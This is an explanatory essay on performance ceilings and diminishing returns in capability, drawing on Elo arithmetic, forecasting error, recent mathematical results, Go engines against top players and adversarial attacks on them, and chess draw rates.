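# Diminishing returns in capability: how close performance is to its ceiling, and when more capability stops being better

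## What a performance ceiling is and how one can be known

A performance ceiling is the best performance possible on a task, given the task's rules and the information available. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, which most adults reach. A careful player never loses, so the best anyone can do against one is draw. The hundred-metre sprint presumably has a ceiling too, set by the properties of muscle and bone, but nobody knows what it is. Headroom is the distance between present performance and the ceiling.

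Headroom became a practical question once computer programs began to outperform the best people at one task after another. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which showed that the strongest humans had been playing below the game's ceiling. The match did not show how far below the ceiling they were, or how close AlphaGo was to it. Similar questions arise for weather forecasts, election forecasts and political persuasion. They are part of a wider debate about how much better than people machines could become, and how much difference that would make.

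People in that argument often use "diminishing returns" to mean at least three different things. The first is that each unit of effort produces less skill, as when a laboratory doubles the computing power behind a program and gets half the improvement that the last doubling brought. The second is that each unit of skill improves the result less, as when a program gets stronger but was already winning nearly every game. The third is that more skill makes the result worse, which can happen when an assistant is right so often that its user stops looking for the remaining mistakes.

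The difficulty of improving and the value of improving can change independently. Skill may be getting much harder to gain in a field where every small gain is still very valuable, and easier to gain in a field where nobody needs more of it. A high score also doesn't guarantee that further gains will have small effects. Suppose a job has many steps and one error ruins the whole job. A worker who gets 99% of steps right has a 90% chance of finishing about ten steps without error. At 99.9%, the worker has the same chance of finishing about 105 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy therefore lets the worker take on jobs about ten times as long.

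### Measuring strength and error

For games there is a standard unit, the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo devised. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose a player rated 2,000 meets one rated 1,800. Then d is 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points over a hundred games. If the difference is 400, E is 10/11, or about 0.91, which is a score of 10 to 1.

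The formula also shows how further gains in skill can improve results less and less. Against an opponent of fixed strength, a player who starts out equal and gains 200 rating points scores 26 more points per hundred games. The next 200 rating points add about 15, the next 200 about 6, and the 200 after that about 2. Against a stronger opponent, if there is one, the extra skill makes a larger difference again.

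Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the scale has no fixed point for perfect play. If a game is a draw when neither side makes a mistake, a perfect player cannot be rated far above opponents who rarely make mistakes, however many games they play. A shrinking gap between the top programs may therefore mean that they are close to the ceiling, or only that the usual match format no longer separates them.

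Forecasting needs a different idea, because even the best possible forecaster is sometimes wrong. The error that remains for the best possible predictor, using the information at hand, is the irreducible error. A small calculation makes it concrete. Suppose that on days that look a certain way to a forecaster, rain follows 70% of the time. Score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so that lower is better. A forecaster who always says 70% averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is 0.21. One who says 80% averages 0.22. In general, if p is the true chance and q the forecast,

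expected squared error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Skill can shrink the term (q − p)² to nothing. It cannot touch p(1 − p), which here is 0.21.

New information can raise the ceiling, even if the forecaster is no more skilled. If an instrument sorted those same days into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of rain and the other with a 50% chance, the best possible scores would be 0.09 and 0.25, for an average of 0.17. So a claim that someone has reached the limit of prediction is incomplete without a description of the information available to them.

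### Proofs, noise and plateaus

The most certain way to know a ceiling is to prove it, which requires a method that reaches the ceiling and an argument that no method can go beyond it. For example, five items can be arranged in 120 different orders. Each comparison between two items has two outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders, which is too few to always sort five items. A known procedure always sorts them in seven, so seven is the ceiling as long as procedures can only compare pairs. For some board games, an exact solver, a program that proves the value of a position instead of estimating it, can establish a ceiling in a similar way. But the argument that no method can do better has to cover methods nobody has thought of, and for most interesting tasks no one knows how to make it.

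When a task involves chance, one can instead model the noise and work out how well the best predictor would do, as in the rain example. The result depends on the accuracy of the model, and variation that looks like chance to one forecaster may be a pattern to another with more data or a better theory. Estimating the true chance of something also takes many comparable cases, which are available for rain but not for elections. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nonetheless argue that human forecasters of political events already perform close to the irreducible error.

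Finally, if performance has hardly improved for years despite serious effort, one can infer that it is probably near its ceiling. This is the weakest of the three grounds, because performance also plateaus when a method has reached its limit and nobody has found the next one.

Matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers used in computer graphics and AI, shows how far off the inference can be. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n³ multiplications, and people believed for centuries that this was the fastest way (Quanta Magazine, 2021). In 1969 Volker Strassen, who had reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two grids need eight multiplications, found a way to use seven, which lowers the exponent to about 2.81. By 1987 it was near 2.38. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that progress after that was "small and … extremely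 difficult to obtain", and by 2024 the best exponent was about 2.371. Few thought this was the true limit, and many expected it to be 2, the lowest conceivable value, because the answer has n² entries to fill in. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues voicing "extreme confidence" in 2, although he saw no strong argument for it. Then in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is attainable, and on 24 November a second one that nothing lower is, with the exponent formalised in the proof-checking language Lean (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). This value is about 0.12 below the plateau and 0.25 above the most popular guess.

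A 2015 result had suggested that the plateau was a limit of the method. Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and Le Gall proved that the standard approach could not get below about 2.3725, and that broad generalisations of it could not get below about 2.308, according to the problem-catalogue entry *Matrix Multiplication*. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that arguments like those in the new method stop at exactly 9/4, but that result alone left open whether a different method could go lower. A proof by contradiction showed that none can. As Maier explains it, an algorithm that beat 9/4 would allow one to repeatedly compress a type of network that checks whether a list contains repeats. After enough rounds of compression, the networks would need fewer resources than the minimum established by a separate theorem.

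Other presumed ceilings also proved wrong in 2026. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of N samples into its frequencies, had needed on the order of N log N steps since the 1960s. Aaronson reports that the number needed is actually close to N times the square root of log N, with a proof that no method can do much better. In May OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had thought for decades that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement, but there are substantially better ones.

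The best method for multiplying n-digit whole numbers took about n log n steps, and most experts considered that optimal. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), David Harvey, who co-wrote that method, judged it plausible that an algorithm found by AI takes fewer steps. The algorithm would save a factor of log n raised to the power 2^−182, which is so small that commentators made fun of it. Harvey calls the saving enormous because it is far larger than the theoretical gains from earlier breakthroughs on the problem. Both reactions make sense, because a performance ceiling can be higher than most experts thought even if the extra room has no practical use.

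Experts' guesses about limits still have some value, and these cases stand out because the guess failed. Harvey remarks that most of the striking results released alongside the multiplication algorithm were at least expected to be true. Pure mathematics is also unusual in that a new idea can end a plateau overnight, without new measurements. In a noisy task, thirty years without improvement might be better evidence of a limit.

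### Tests that fill up first

Some plateaus are caused by the test. A test is saturated when scores on it can no longer rise much, whether or not ability can. If a class sat the same kind of arithmetic paper every year from the age of eight, its marks would climb steeply and then flatten just below 100%. Someone who saw only those marks might conclude that the pupils stopped learning mathematics at twelve, even if they had gone on to algebra and calculus, which the paper doesn't test. Errors in the answer key can make scores level off noticeably below full marks. If the key is wrong on three questions in a hundred, a candidate who makes no mistakes scores 97.

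Performance can also seem close to its ceiling because of how the test is scored. Suppose a program answers 98% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. Now count a question as passed only if the program answers it correctly ten times in a row. If its mistakes are random, the pass rate drops to 0.98^10, or about 82%, and the room for improvement grows from two points to eighteen. If it fails the same few questions every time, the stricter scoring changes nothing. The single-try score is a fair measure when a person can quickly check an answer and ask again, but a program that runs unattended for hours needs to be consistent.

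### How far above people the ceiling might lie

Nobody in the general dispute denies that ceilings exist. People disagree about how large the gap is between the best human thinking and the best possible thinking, and how much of that gap matters.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, argued in a series of posts in March 2026 that intelligence is a conversion ratio, not an unbounded quantity like height. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Such a ratio has a best value because a given amount of experience contains limited information about the next task, which is much the same reason that forecasts have an irreducible error. Chollet compares getting smarter to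 "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, and past some point the ball is so round that more polishing hardly matters. He grants that individual people fall short of the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those from outside tools.

Knowing that a bound exists does not establish how near people are to it, and the argument still lacks evidence on that point. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but calls the rest of Chollet's argument mostly wrong. One can also accept that a bound exists and still doubt that the last small improvements are worth little, because a tenth of a percent can make a large difference over a long chain of steps.

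The economist Noah Smith partly agrees with Chollet. He suggests that people may already be near the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and making sound everyday judgements. A machine may surpass any mathematician and still never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch. But Smith expects large gains from other sources. One can copy a machine mind by building more data centres, whereas the supply of people depends on birth rates. Machines could also gather know-how that is now scattered among thousands of employees. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking equipment depend on many small tricks that no single employee knows in full. There may also be regularities in nature or society that are too intricate for a person to state or pass on but that a machine could exploit. Smith disagrees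 with Chollet on this point, because people on a team, even with good tools, can share what they know only through speech and writing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, holds that the whole range of human intelligence is small compared with what is possible. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of minds. The usual argument for this view is that human brains are nearly identical in design and evolved under constraints that don't apply to computers, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses. One objection is that evolution would have kept increasing intelligence until the returns fell off. This would be true only if the benefits of greater intelligence went to the individual who bore its burdens, which is doubtful when a whole group benefits from its cleverest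 member.

*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects evidence against the view that the human range is narrow. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2,800 for a world champion. By the Elo formula, that gap gives the beginner an expected score of one point in 100,000 games. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human scale. If human abilities covered only a small part of what is possible, one might expect machines to have passed through the human range quickly. This is decent evidence about a few board games, but it only bears on how the human range compares with the space below it. AI Impacts explicitly leaves aside how far the space above extends, which is the other half of Yudkowsky's claim.

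The three views imply different results on particular tasks. If Chollet is right, the best programs should have only a modest lead over the best people when both have the same time, information and tools, and that lead should level off as the programs improve. A huge lead would be weaker evidence against him if it came entirely from faster calculation than if it remained when the machine had to play on first impressions. Yudkowsky's view implies that wherever the rules and the noise leave room, programs should pass the champions and keep improving until the champions look weak. A few tasks with low ceilings, such as noughts and crosses, would not count against his view, but it would be in difficulty if many important tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, turned out to have ceilings near the level of the best people. Smith should expect little gain in single judgements made from thin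 evidence, and a great deal wherever speed, copying or the quantity of data matters. A program that beat the best human forecasters by a wide margin while reading the same news would be evidence against the first expectation, and a thousand copies that achieved no more than one would be evidence against the second.

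## Go: how far AlphaGo and its successors are from perfect play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black moves first. Stones stay where they are placed, but a player can remove a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty intersection next to it. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other. Under Chinese rules, players score one point for each of their stones on the board at the end and one for each empty intersection that only their stones enclose, which is called territory.

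Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets extra points, called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. Nobody has proved what komi would make the game exactly even, but strong players think it is 6 or 7. If it is 7, then without komi Black starts 7 points ahead and would be 7 points behind after passing on the first turn, so an extra move at the start is worth about 14 points.

When the players differ in strength, the weaker one can take Black and place two or more handicap stones before White's first move, and White gives up the komi. By the same reckoning, a two-stone handicap is worth about 21 points, 7 for moving first without komi and 14 for the extra stone. Engines estimate slightly less, 18 or 19 points. Go players also measure skill in stones, and a difference of one stone, or one rank, means about 14 points a game.

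Headroom is easier to quantify in Go than in most games because Go is scored in points. One can measure how far a player is from perfect play by how many points their mistakes lose over a whole game.

Professionals were guessing at their distance from perfect play long before there were strong programs. According to an old story, a top professional said he could play against God with a three-stone handicap. The forum thread *Human level far below the optimum* (hyperpape and Bonobo) repeats the story, and Bonobo attributes it from memory to the Japanese master Otake Hideo. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) starts from a similar report in a book by the Go programmer Bruce Wilcox. Most estimates in that report placed God three ranks above the top professionals, and one professional supposedly would not bet his life on a game against God with fewer than four stones.

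BobMyers tried to replace these anecdotes with an argument. He assumed that in about half of professional games, later analysis finds a clear win that the loser missed. A player who found those wins during the game would score 75% instead of 50%, which he took to be worth a stone and a half. He guessed that a perfect player's margin over professionals would be three times as large, or four and a half stones. Another poster objected that the same analysis would also improve the winner's moves.

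### Handicaps between versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind later measured some handicaps between programs. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gave the figures in May 2017 during AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen. Okun reported from the event that AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015, could give four stones to the best earlier programs, which played like strong amateurs. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, could give AlphaGo Fan three stones. AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 games in a row against top professionals, could give AlphaGo Lee three.

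Added together, these differences would put Master ten stones above the programs of 2015 and at least three above Lee Sedol, who lost to the weaker version by four games to one. Silver warned, however, that the stones do not necessarily convert into human handicaps. Professionals at the event suggested that this was because AlphaGo played safe moves that gave up points when it was ahead. Ke Jie had just come within half a point of it. A version that starts with a three-stone lead may give up most of it, whereas a person would keep it.

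Programs can also be much better or worse at handicap games than at even ones. David Wu, who wrote the open-source engine KataGo and posts as lightvector, gives figures for this in *Strength as error distribution*, a 2020 discussion by moha and Friday9i. Special training made KataGo about 250 Elo points stronger when giving handicaps and raised its winning rate in some match-ups from 25% to 75% when receiving them, but hardly changed its strength in even games. Wu estimated that two programs could keep the same strength in even games while their results with a three-stone handicap swung by 400 to 700 Elo points, depending on which had trained for handicap games.

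If Master can give AlphaGo Lee three stones and AlphaGo Lee can give AlphaGo Fan three, Master can't necessarily give AlphaGo Fan six, because each version may have learned to exploit the particular habits of the one before. In the same discussion, a poster called gennan fitted a curve that converts DeepMind's published Elo ratings into European amateur ranks. It puts Master only about one and a half ranks above AlphaGo Lee, half of what Silver's figure suggests. The curve is a hobbyist's fit and may be far off, but it would be hard to show that Silver's figure better predicts how Master would do against people.

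### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

A more useful measurement came in July 2026, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, receiving a two-stone handicap. KataGo's record suggested that two stones would be too few. It had dominated professionals at two stones and had often won at three or four, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. The Korea Times reported that some analysts thought Shin might need even six. In practice, he had never beaten a similarly strong engine at two stones (IBTimes Australia, *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*). Shin told reporters before the match that he chose two because he considered an even game hopeless and thought three would make him the favourite (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

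Shin was allowed much more thinking time than KataGo. He had five hours a game and, once those ran out, 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo ran on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, and could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds (Korea JoongAng Daily). Even in the longest game, which lasted 290 moves, it had at most 48 minutes of thinking time.

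| Game | Result | Moves | Points Shin lost, net, from a start of +18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation, 28.8 points ahead | 245 | 47.3 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

KataGo's second move in the first game was so unusual that it made Shin's month of preparation useless, although he thought the move lost about a point. He kept the lead until around move 100, when he tried to split White's groups and failed. Two days later he steered into a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board early and gave KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. He won the last game by building territory and avoiding fights.

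The right-hand column of the table comes from simple bookkeeping. The final margin is the starting advantage, minus the points that Shin's mistakes lost, plus the points that KataGo's mistakes lost. So

Shin's losses = (18.5 − final margin) + KataGo's losses

In the second game, Shin lost 14 more points to mistakes than KataGo did. The score would be the same whether KataGo lost 5 points and Shin lost 19, or KataGo lost 40 and Shin lost 54. The match therefore sets a minimum for how far the best human was from perfect play in those three games, but doesn't show how far KataGo was.

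The minimum is approximate. The starting value of 18.5 points is the engine's unproven estimate. A player in the lead may also give up points on purpose to make the win safer, as Shin was trying to do, and those points count as losses even when giving them up is sensible. A player who has fallen behind takes risks that usually make things worse, so much of the 47 points in the first game probably came after the game was lost.

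Three games are also too few to show how often Shin would win. If his true chance in each game had been only one in four, he would still have won at least two of the three about 16% of the time. He said he could not be confident of consistently beating KataGo at two stones. Still, his two wins at two stones are hard to reconcile with a need for six, at least under these conditions. The gap would have been wider if KataGo had run on a faster machine or Shin had had less time. Humans had also narrowed it through ten years of practice with engines, and the commentator Park Jung-sang thought that without this practice even three stones would have been difficult.

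In the old question of how many stones God could give a human, God starts from a position that is lost against flawless replies. If only winning counts, every move there is equally losing, so perfect play does not favour any of them. Even a player who always minimised the loss in points would be assuming flawless replies, and so would have no reason to set traps. KataGo might therefore be able to give a person more stones than some perfect players could. The number of points lost per game avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the opponent finds difficult.

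### Why rating points and board points diverge

Elo ratings don't give a simple measure of the remaining distance, because the value of a stone in Elo points depends on how strong the players are. In the forum thread *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* (2020), gennan and moha discuss figures from the European Go database. One rank is worth about 50 Elo points among middling amateurs, 100 among strong ones and 200 near the top of the amateur scale. Stronger players are more consistent, so the same lead in points on the board decides more of their games.

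The effect is larger for engines. In 2020 KataGo estimated Black's chance of winning at 44% on an empty board with a komi of 7.5, and at 6.2% if Black passed. By the Elo formula, that pass is equivalent to losing 430 points. Before the games in Seoul, the broadcasters' model gave Shin a 99% chance of winning with his two stones, which corresponds to an advantage of about 800 Elo points. That estimate would be reasonable for a game between two copies of KataGo, but Shin is a human player, and he lost the first game.

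Compared with the range of human skill, the machines' lead looks much smaller in ranks than in Elo points. On gennan's curve, about 28 ranks separate a weak club player from the best human, and fewer than two separate the best human from AlphaGo Zero, the successor to Master. In Elo points, the same distances are about 2,950 and 1,430. The human range is therefore about sixteen times as wide as the machine's lead in ranks, but only about twice as wide in Elo. Ranks are more informative about how much better the moves could be, because Elo ratings measure how often better moves lead to a win.

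Near perfect play, a large gap in Elo could amount to less than one handicap stone. A poster in the thread on the human level imagined a player more than 1,000 Elo points below perfection whom a perfect player still could not beat after giving one stone. He said he would call that player close to perfect.

Others looked for an upper limit on how many Elo points one point on the board can be worth. moha assumed an exactly fair komi, so that two perfect players always tie. A player who makes a one-point mistake in every second game and otherwise plays perfectly would then tie half the games against a perfect opponent and lose the other half. That is a score of 25%, which puts the player about 200 Elo points below the opponent for an average loss of half a point a game. If each further drop of 200 Elo points means losing at least another half point a game, one point on the board can never be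 worth more than 400 Elo points, and a stone, counted as 14 points, never more than 5,600. gennan applied this to Leela Zero, an open-source engine with a rating of about 16,000 from games against itself. If it was one stone from perfection, a perfect player's rating could not exceed 21,600.

Wu doubted it and tested the reasoning on chess. A chess game has three results, so a player can lose at most two units, from a win to a draw and from a draw to a loss. By moha's rule, the whole scale should then span no more than 800 Elo points. But a casual player rated 1,400 is already about 1,400 points below the best people, and engines are far above them. Wu argued that most mistakes don't change the theoretical result but make the position slightly harder to play. After several of them, a mistake that does change the result becomes much more likely, so a player who makes fewer small mistakes wins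 more often.

Wu argued that Go has the same kind of small mistakes, even in the endgame, where moves can have fractional values and the order of play decides which way the total rounds. He expected the Elo range up to perfect play to be finite and not enormous, but thought the last few points could easily be worth much more than 400 Elo each. moha conceded that the assumption about further steps fails in chess, but thought it might still hold in Go.

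Wu's argument is stronger. The calculation is sound for a player one step from perfection, but a player one step further away need not lose another half point. A gain of several hundred Elo points may therefore amount to less than one point on the board, so a rating does not show how far a player is from perfect play.

Ratings from self-play can also rise without the engine getting better against other opponents. KataGo and similar engines learn by playing against themselves, and their developers rate each new version mostly against recent ones and add up the differences. Suppose every version beats the previous one in 55% of games, a difference of 35 Elo points. After a hundred versions, the rating has gone up by 3,500. But if each version learned only how to exploit the last one, the hundredth might do no better than the first against anybody else. In the same way, a player can go from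 rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the previous choice each time. moha remarked that Leela Zero's rating could keep climbing long after the engine had stopped improving.

Much of the rise in ratings surely reflects real improvement, but the ratings soon become too high for any match to confirm. Two KataGo networks from the study described next have self-play ratings of about 7,100 and 13,490. If those ratings are taken literally, the weaker network should score one point in roughly 10,000 trillion games against the stronger.

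### Checking the engine against proofs

No exact solver can handle a full game of Go, but one exists for certain late endgames in which walls of safe stones separate the last few fights. It solves each fight on its own, then works out the best order in which to play them. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used this solver to test the KataGo engine.

The hardest test positions were 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly, so a one-point mistake by White loses the game. The tests also included versions of the puzzles with clearer walls, 126 positions from perfect continuations of some of these, and 371 positions derived from simplified parts of one puzzle. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo's strong network chose an optimal move, first on its own and then with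 a search of 100 visits. A visit is roughly one position the engine examines before it moves.

| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles with clearer walls | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect continuations | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified parts | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The figures in the bottom two rows are higher partly because those positions often have four to ten winning moves, while the puzzles have only one or two. Husna and Müller then had KataGo play the endgames out against the solver, using 500 visits a move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games from the perfect continuations and in every game from the simplified parts.

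More search did not fix the remaining mistakes. As the number of visits doubled ten times, from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one position KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search went deeper. In one of the original puzzles it suggested three different losing moves in different searches and never settled on the only winning one. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further search went into one of the losing moves. The engine's estimates for winning and losing moves were so similar in these positions that choosing a correct one was partly luck. It did badly with long corridors whose values differ only slightly, often preferring a simple capture worth a little less.

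Mathematicians composed these puzzles to be difficult, and KataGo's mistakes are small. Most of them would not matter in an ordinary game with a comfortable lead. But they show that KataGo plays imperfectly even at the end of the game, where there is the least left to calculate. Nobody can run a similar test on the opening, where any larger mistakes would be harder to detect.

Go has been solved from an empty board only at very small sizes. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) gives the result of perfect play for all boards with 4 to 30 points, except single-row boards of 19 points or more. Eleven of these boards had not been solved before under any rules. The paper's program solved the 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes, while the previous best time was more than five hours. A 30-point board has at most about 2 × 10^14 arrangements of stones, compared with about 10^172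 for a full board of 361 points.

The work also showed how much the result of perfect play can depend on a repetition rule that seldom matters in human games. Without a ban on repetition, players could capture and recapture the same stone forever. The simplest ban, basic ko, stops a player from immediately recreating the previous position. Positional superko, which is in the written Chinese rules, forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. On the 4-by-7 board, Black can take all 28 points under a basic-ko rule set but wins by only 12 under superko, because a move in the published perfect line fails. Superko also makes proofs much harder to find, because whether a move is legal depends on the whole history of the game. A solver therefore cannot simply reuse a result when it reaches the same position by another route.

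The 9-by-9 board that beginners use is between these tiny boards and the full one in size. No one has solved it, but KataGo has produced large opening books for it. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most of the lines that the engine rates as draws stayed the same in a new version about 70% larger than the last, while some of its other evaluations changed a great deal. The stable lines may be close to perfect. But more computing keeps changing the engine's evaluations of some moves, even on a board with 81 points, which is much easier than one with 361.

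### Opponents that look for mistakes

Strong engines made their largest known errors against opponents that were looking for such errors. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. The program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict replies during its search. Its training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

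The resulting adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of the time with 10 million visits a move, which takes more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware. The adversary was otherwise a poor player that human amateurs could beat, but a rating based only on the 4,096-visit games would place it about 620 Elo points above KataGo.

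It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only a move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. At 14 points for each extra stone, that handicap is worth about 119 points, so the bot must have lost at least that many more points through mistakes than the researcher did in a single game.

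Wu responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from such positions, and the original adversary stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

Wu's team had trained KataGo's December 2023 network on the ring positions, but a new adversary still won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the same research, reports that the adversary's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Wu's team added examples from the new attacks to the training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. A different attack exploited an unrelated weakness and won 91% of games at 512 visits. In those games, KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and lost a much larger fight as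 a result.

Next the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker but lost 42% of games to the last one, even at 65,536 visits. The defence did make some attacks much harder, since a separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Wu had suggested that KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might evaluate a group's safety with a local rule that fails for large rings. For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the network's design to a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The resulting engine reached about the level of top professionals but still lost 78% of its games to an adapted attack. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an engine that plays only copies of itself seldom encounters positions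 that neither copy would create.

A perfect player would lose none of these games, so an engine's distance from perfect play depends heavily on the opponent. The ring positions rarely come up in normal games, and accounts of Shin's two wins describe ordinary territory and fighting, with no sign of the trick. But against an opponent who aims for ring positions, an engine that beats every professional can lose more than a hundred points in one game.

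### How much room is left

A few people have tried to estimate how many points KataGo loses in an ordinary game. In the 2020 discussion of error distributions, moha worked from the engine's sensitivity to komi. Suppose a player makes about 150 moves, and the loss per move has a mean of m points and a standard deviation of about m, with many tiny losses and a few large ones. If the losses are independent, the total has a mean of 150m and a standard deviation of √150 × m, or about 12m, so the mean is about twelve times the standard deviation. Changing komi by two points shifted KataGo's winning chances against itself by about 12.5 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points for each player's total loss. Twelve times that is a little over 50 points a game, or 3.8 stones.

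Friday9i measured how many points the engine gains from more search and arrived at about three and a half stones. gennan had guessed that the best engines lose only about 10 points a game, but moha thought that figure was too low.

None of these figures is very reliable. In the 2026 broadcast, 18.5 points meant a 99% chance of winning. From this, moha's method gives a spread of about 5.6 points and a distance from perfect play of nearly 70, which would mean KataGo had become worse in six years. If the true chance was 99.9%, the distance drops to about 50. The method also misses any mistake that both copies of an engine share. If neither copy can punish a bad opening move, the move loses no points in self-play and adds nothing to the spread of results. Such mistakes would make the true distance larger than the estimate.

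KataGo has improved since 2020, so it should now be closer to perfect play. A leading engine probably loses between 10 and 50 points in an ordinary game, or roughly one to three and a half stones, though nothing rigorous rules out a figure outside that range. Unlike handicaps between programs, losses in points can be added, because both players' losses are measured from the same perfect result. Adding Shin's middle result, a net loss of 14 points, would put the best human between 24 and 64 points from perfect play, or about two to four and a half stones. The professionals who guessed three or four stones before strong engines existed may have been about right.

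## Chess: engines that almost always draw

Most experts believe that a chess game ends in a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. Nobody has proved this, but the belief is older than computers. Wilhelm Steinitz, who became the first world champion in 1886, wrote that all experts already accepted it, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Three quarters of the games in his title match still had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, fewer than a quarter of the slow games did, because modern players make far fewer mistakes.

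Weak engines also draw less often than strong ones. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had the engine Stockfish play 17,400 games against itself at three reduced strengths. It drew 1.1% of games at the lowest setting, 12.8% at the middle one and 16.2% at the highest, a setting still far below its full strength.

Frequent draws make differences in skill look small in Elo ratings. A chess player can make several small mistakes and still draw, whereas in Go every point lost changes the final margin, and the Elo formula uses only the result. Suppose 98% of games between two players end in draws and the stronger side wins the other 2%. Its score is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02, or 51%, which is a gap of only about 7 Elo points even though the weaker side never wins. The largest possible gap is about 191 points if half the games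 are draws, 70 if 80% are, and 35 if 90% are.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in 2017 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan points out that this result amounts to a rating advantage of only 100 Elo points. AlphaZero's rating was less than 700 points above the best humans in chess but more than 1,500 above them in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with few draws. Regan attributes the smaller lead in chess to draws.

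### Results from the normal starting position

Correspondence tournaments have probably produced the best chess ever played from the normal starting position. A game can take years, and players may use engines, databases of earlier games and tables of solved endgames. The table shows the rising share of draws in the correspondence world championship final. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

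| Final | Years | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 37% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

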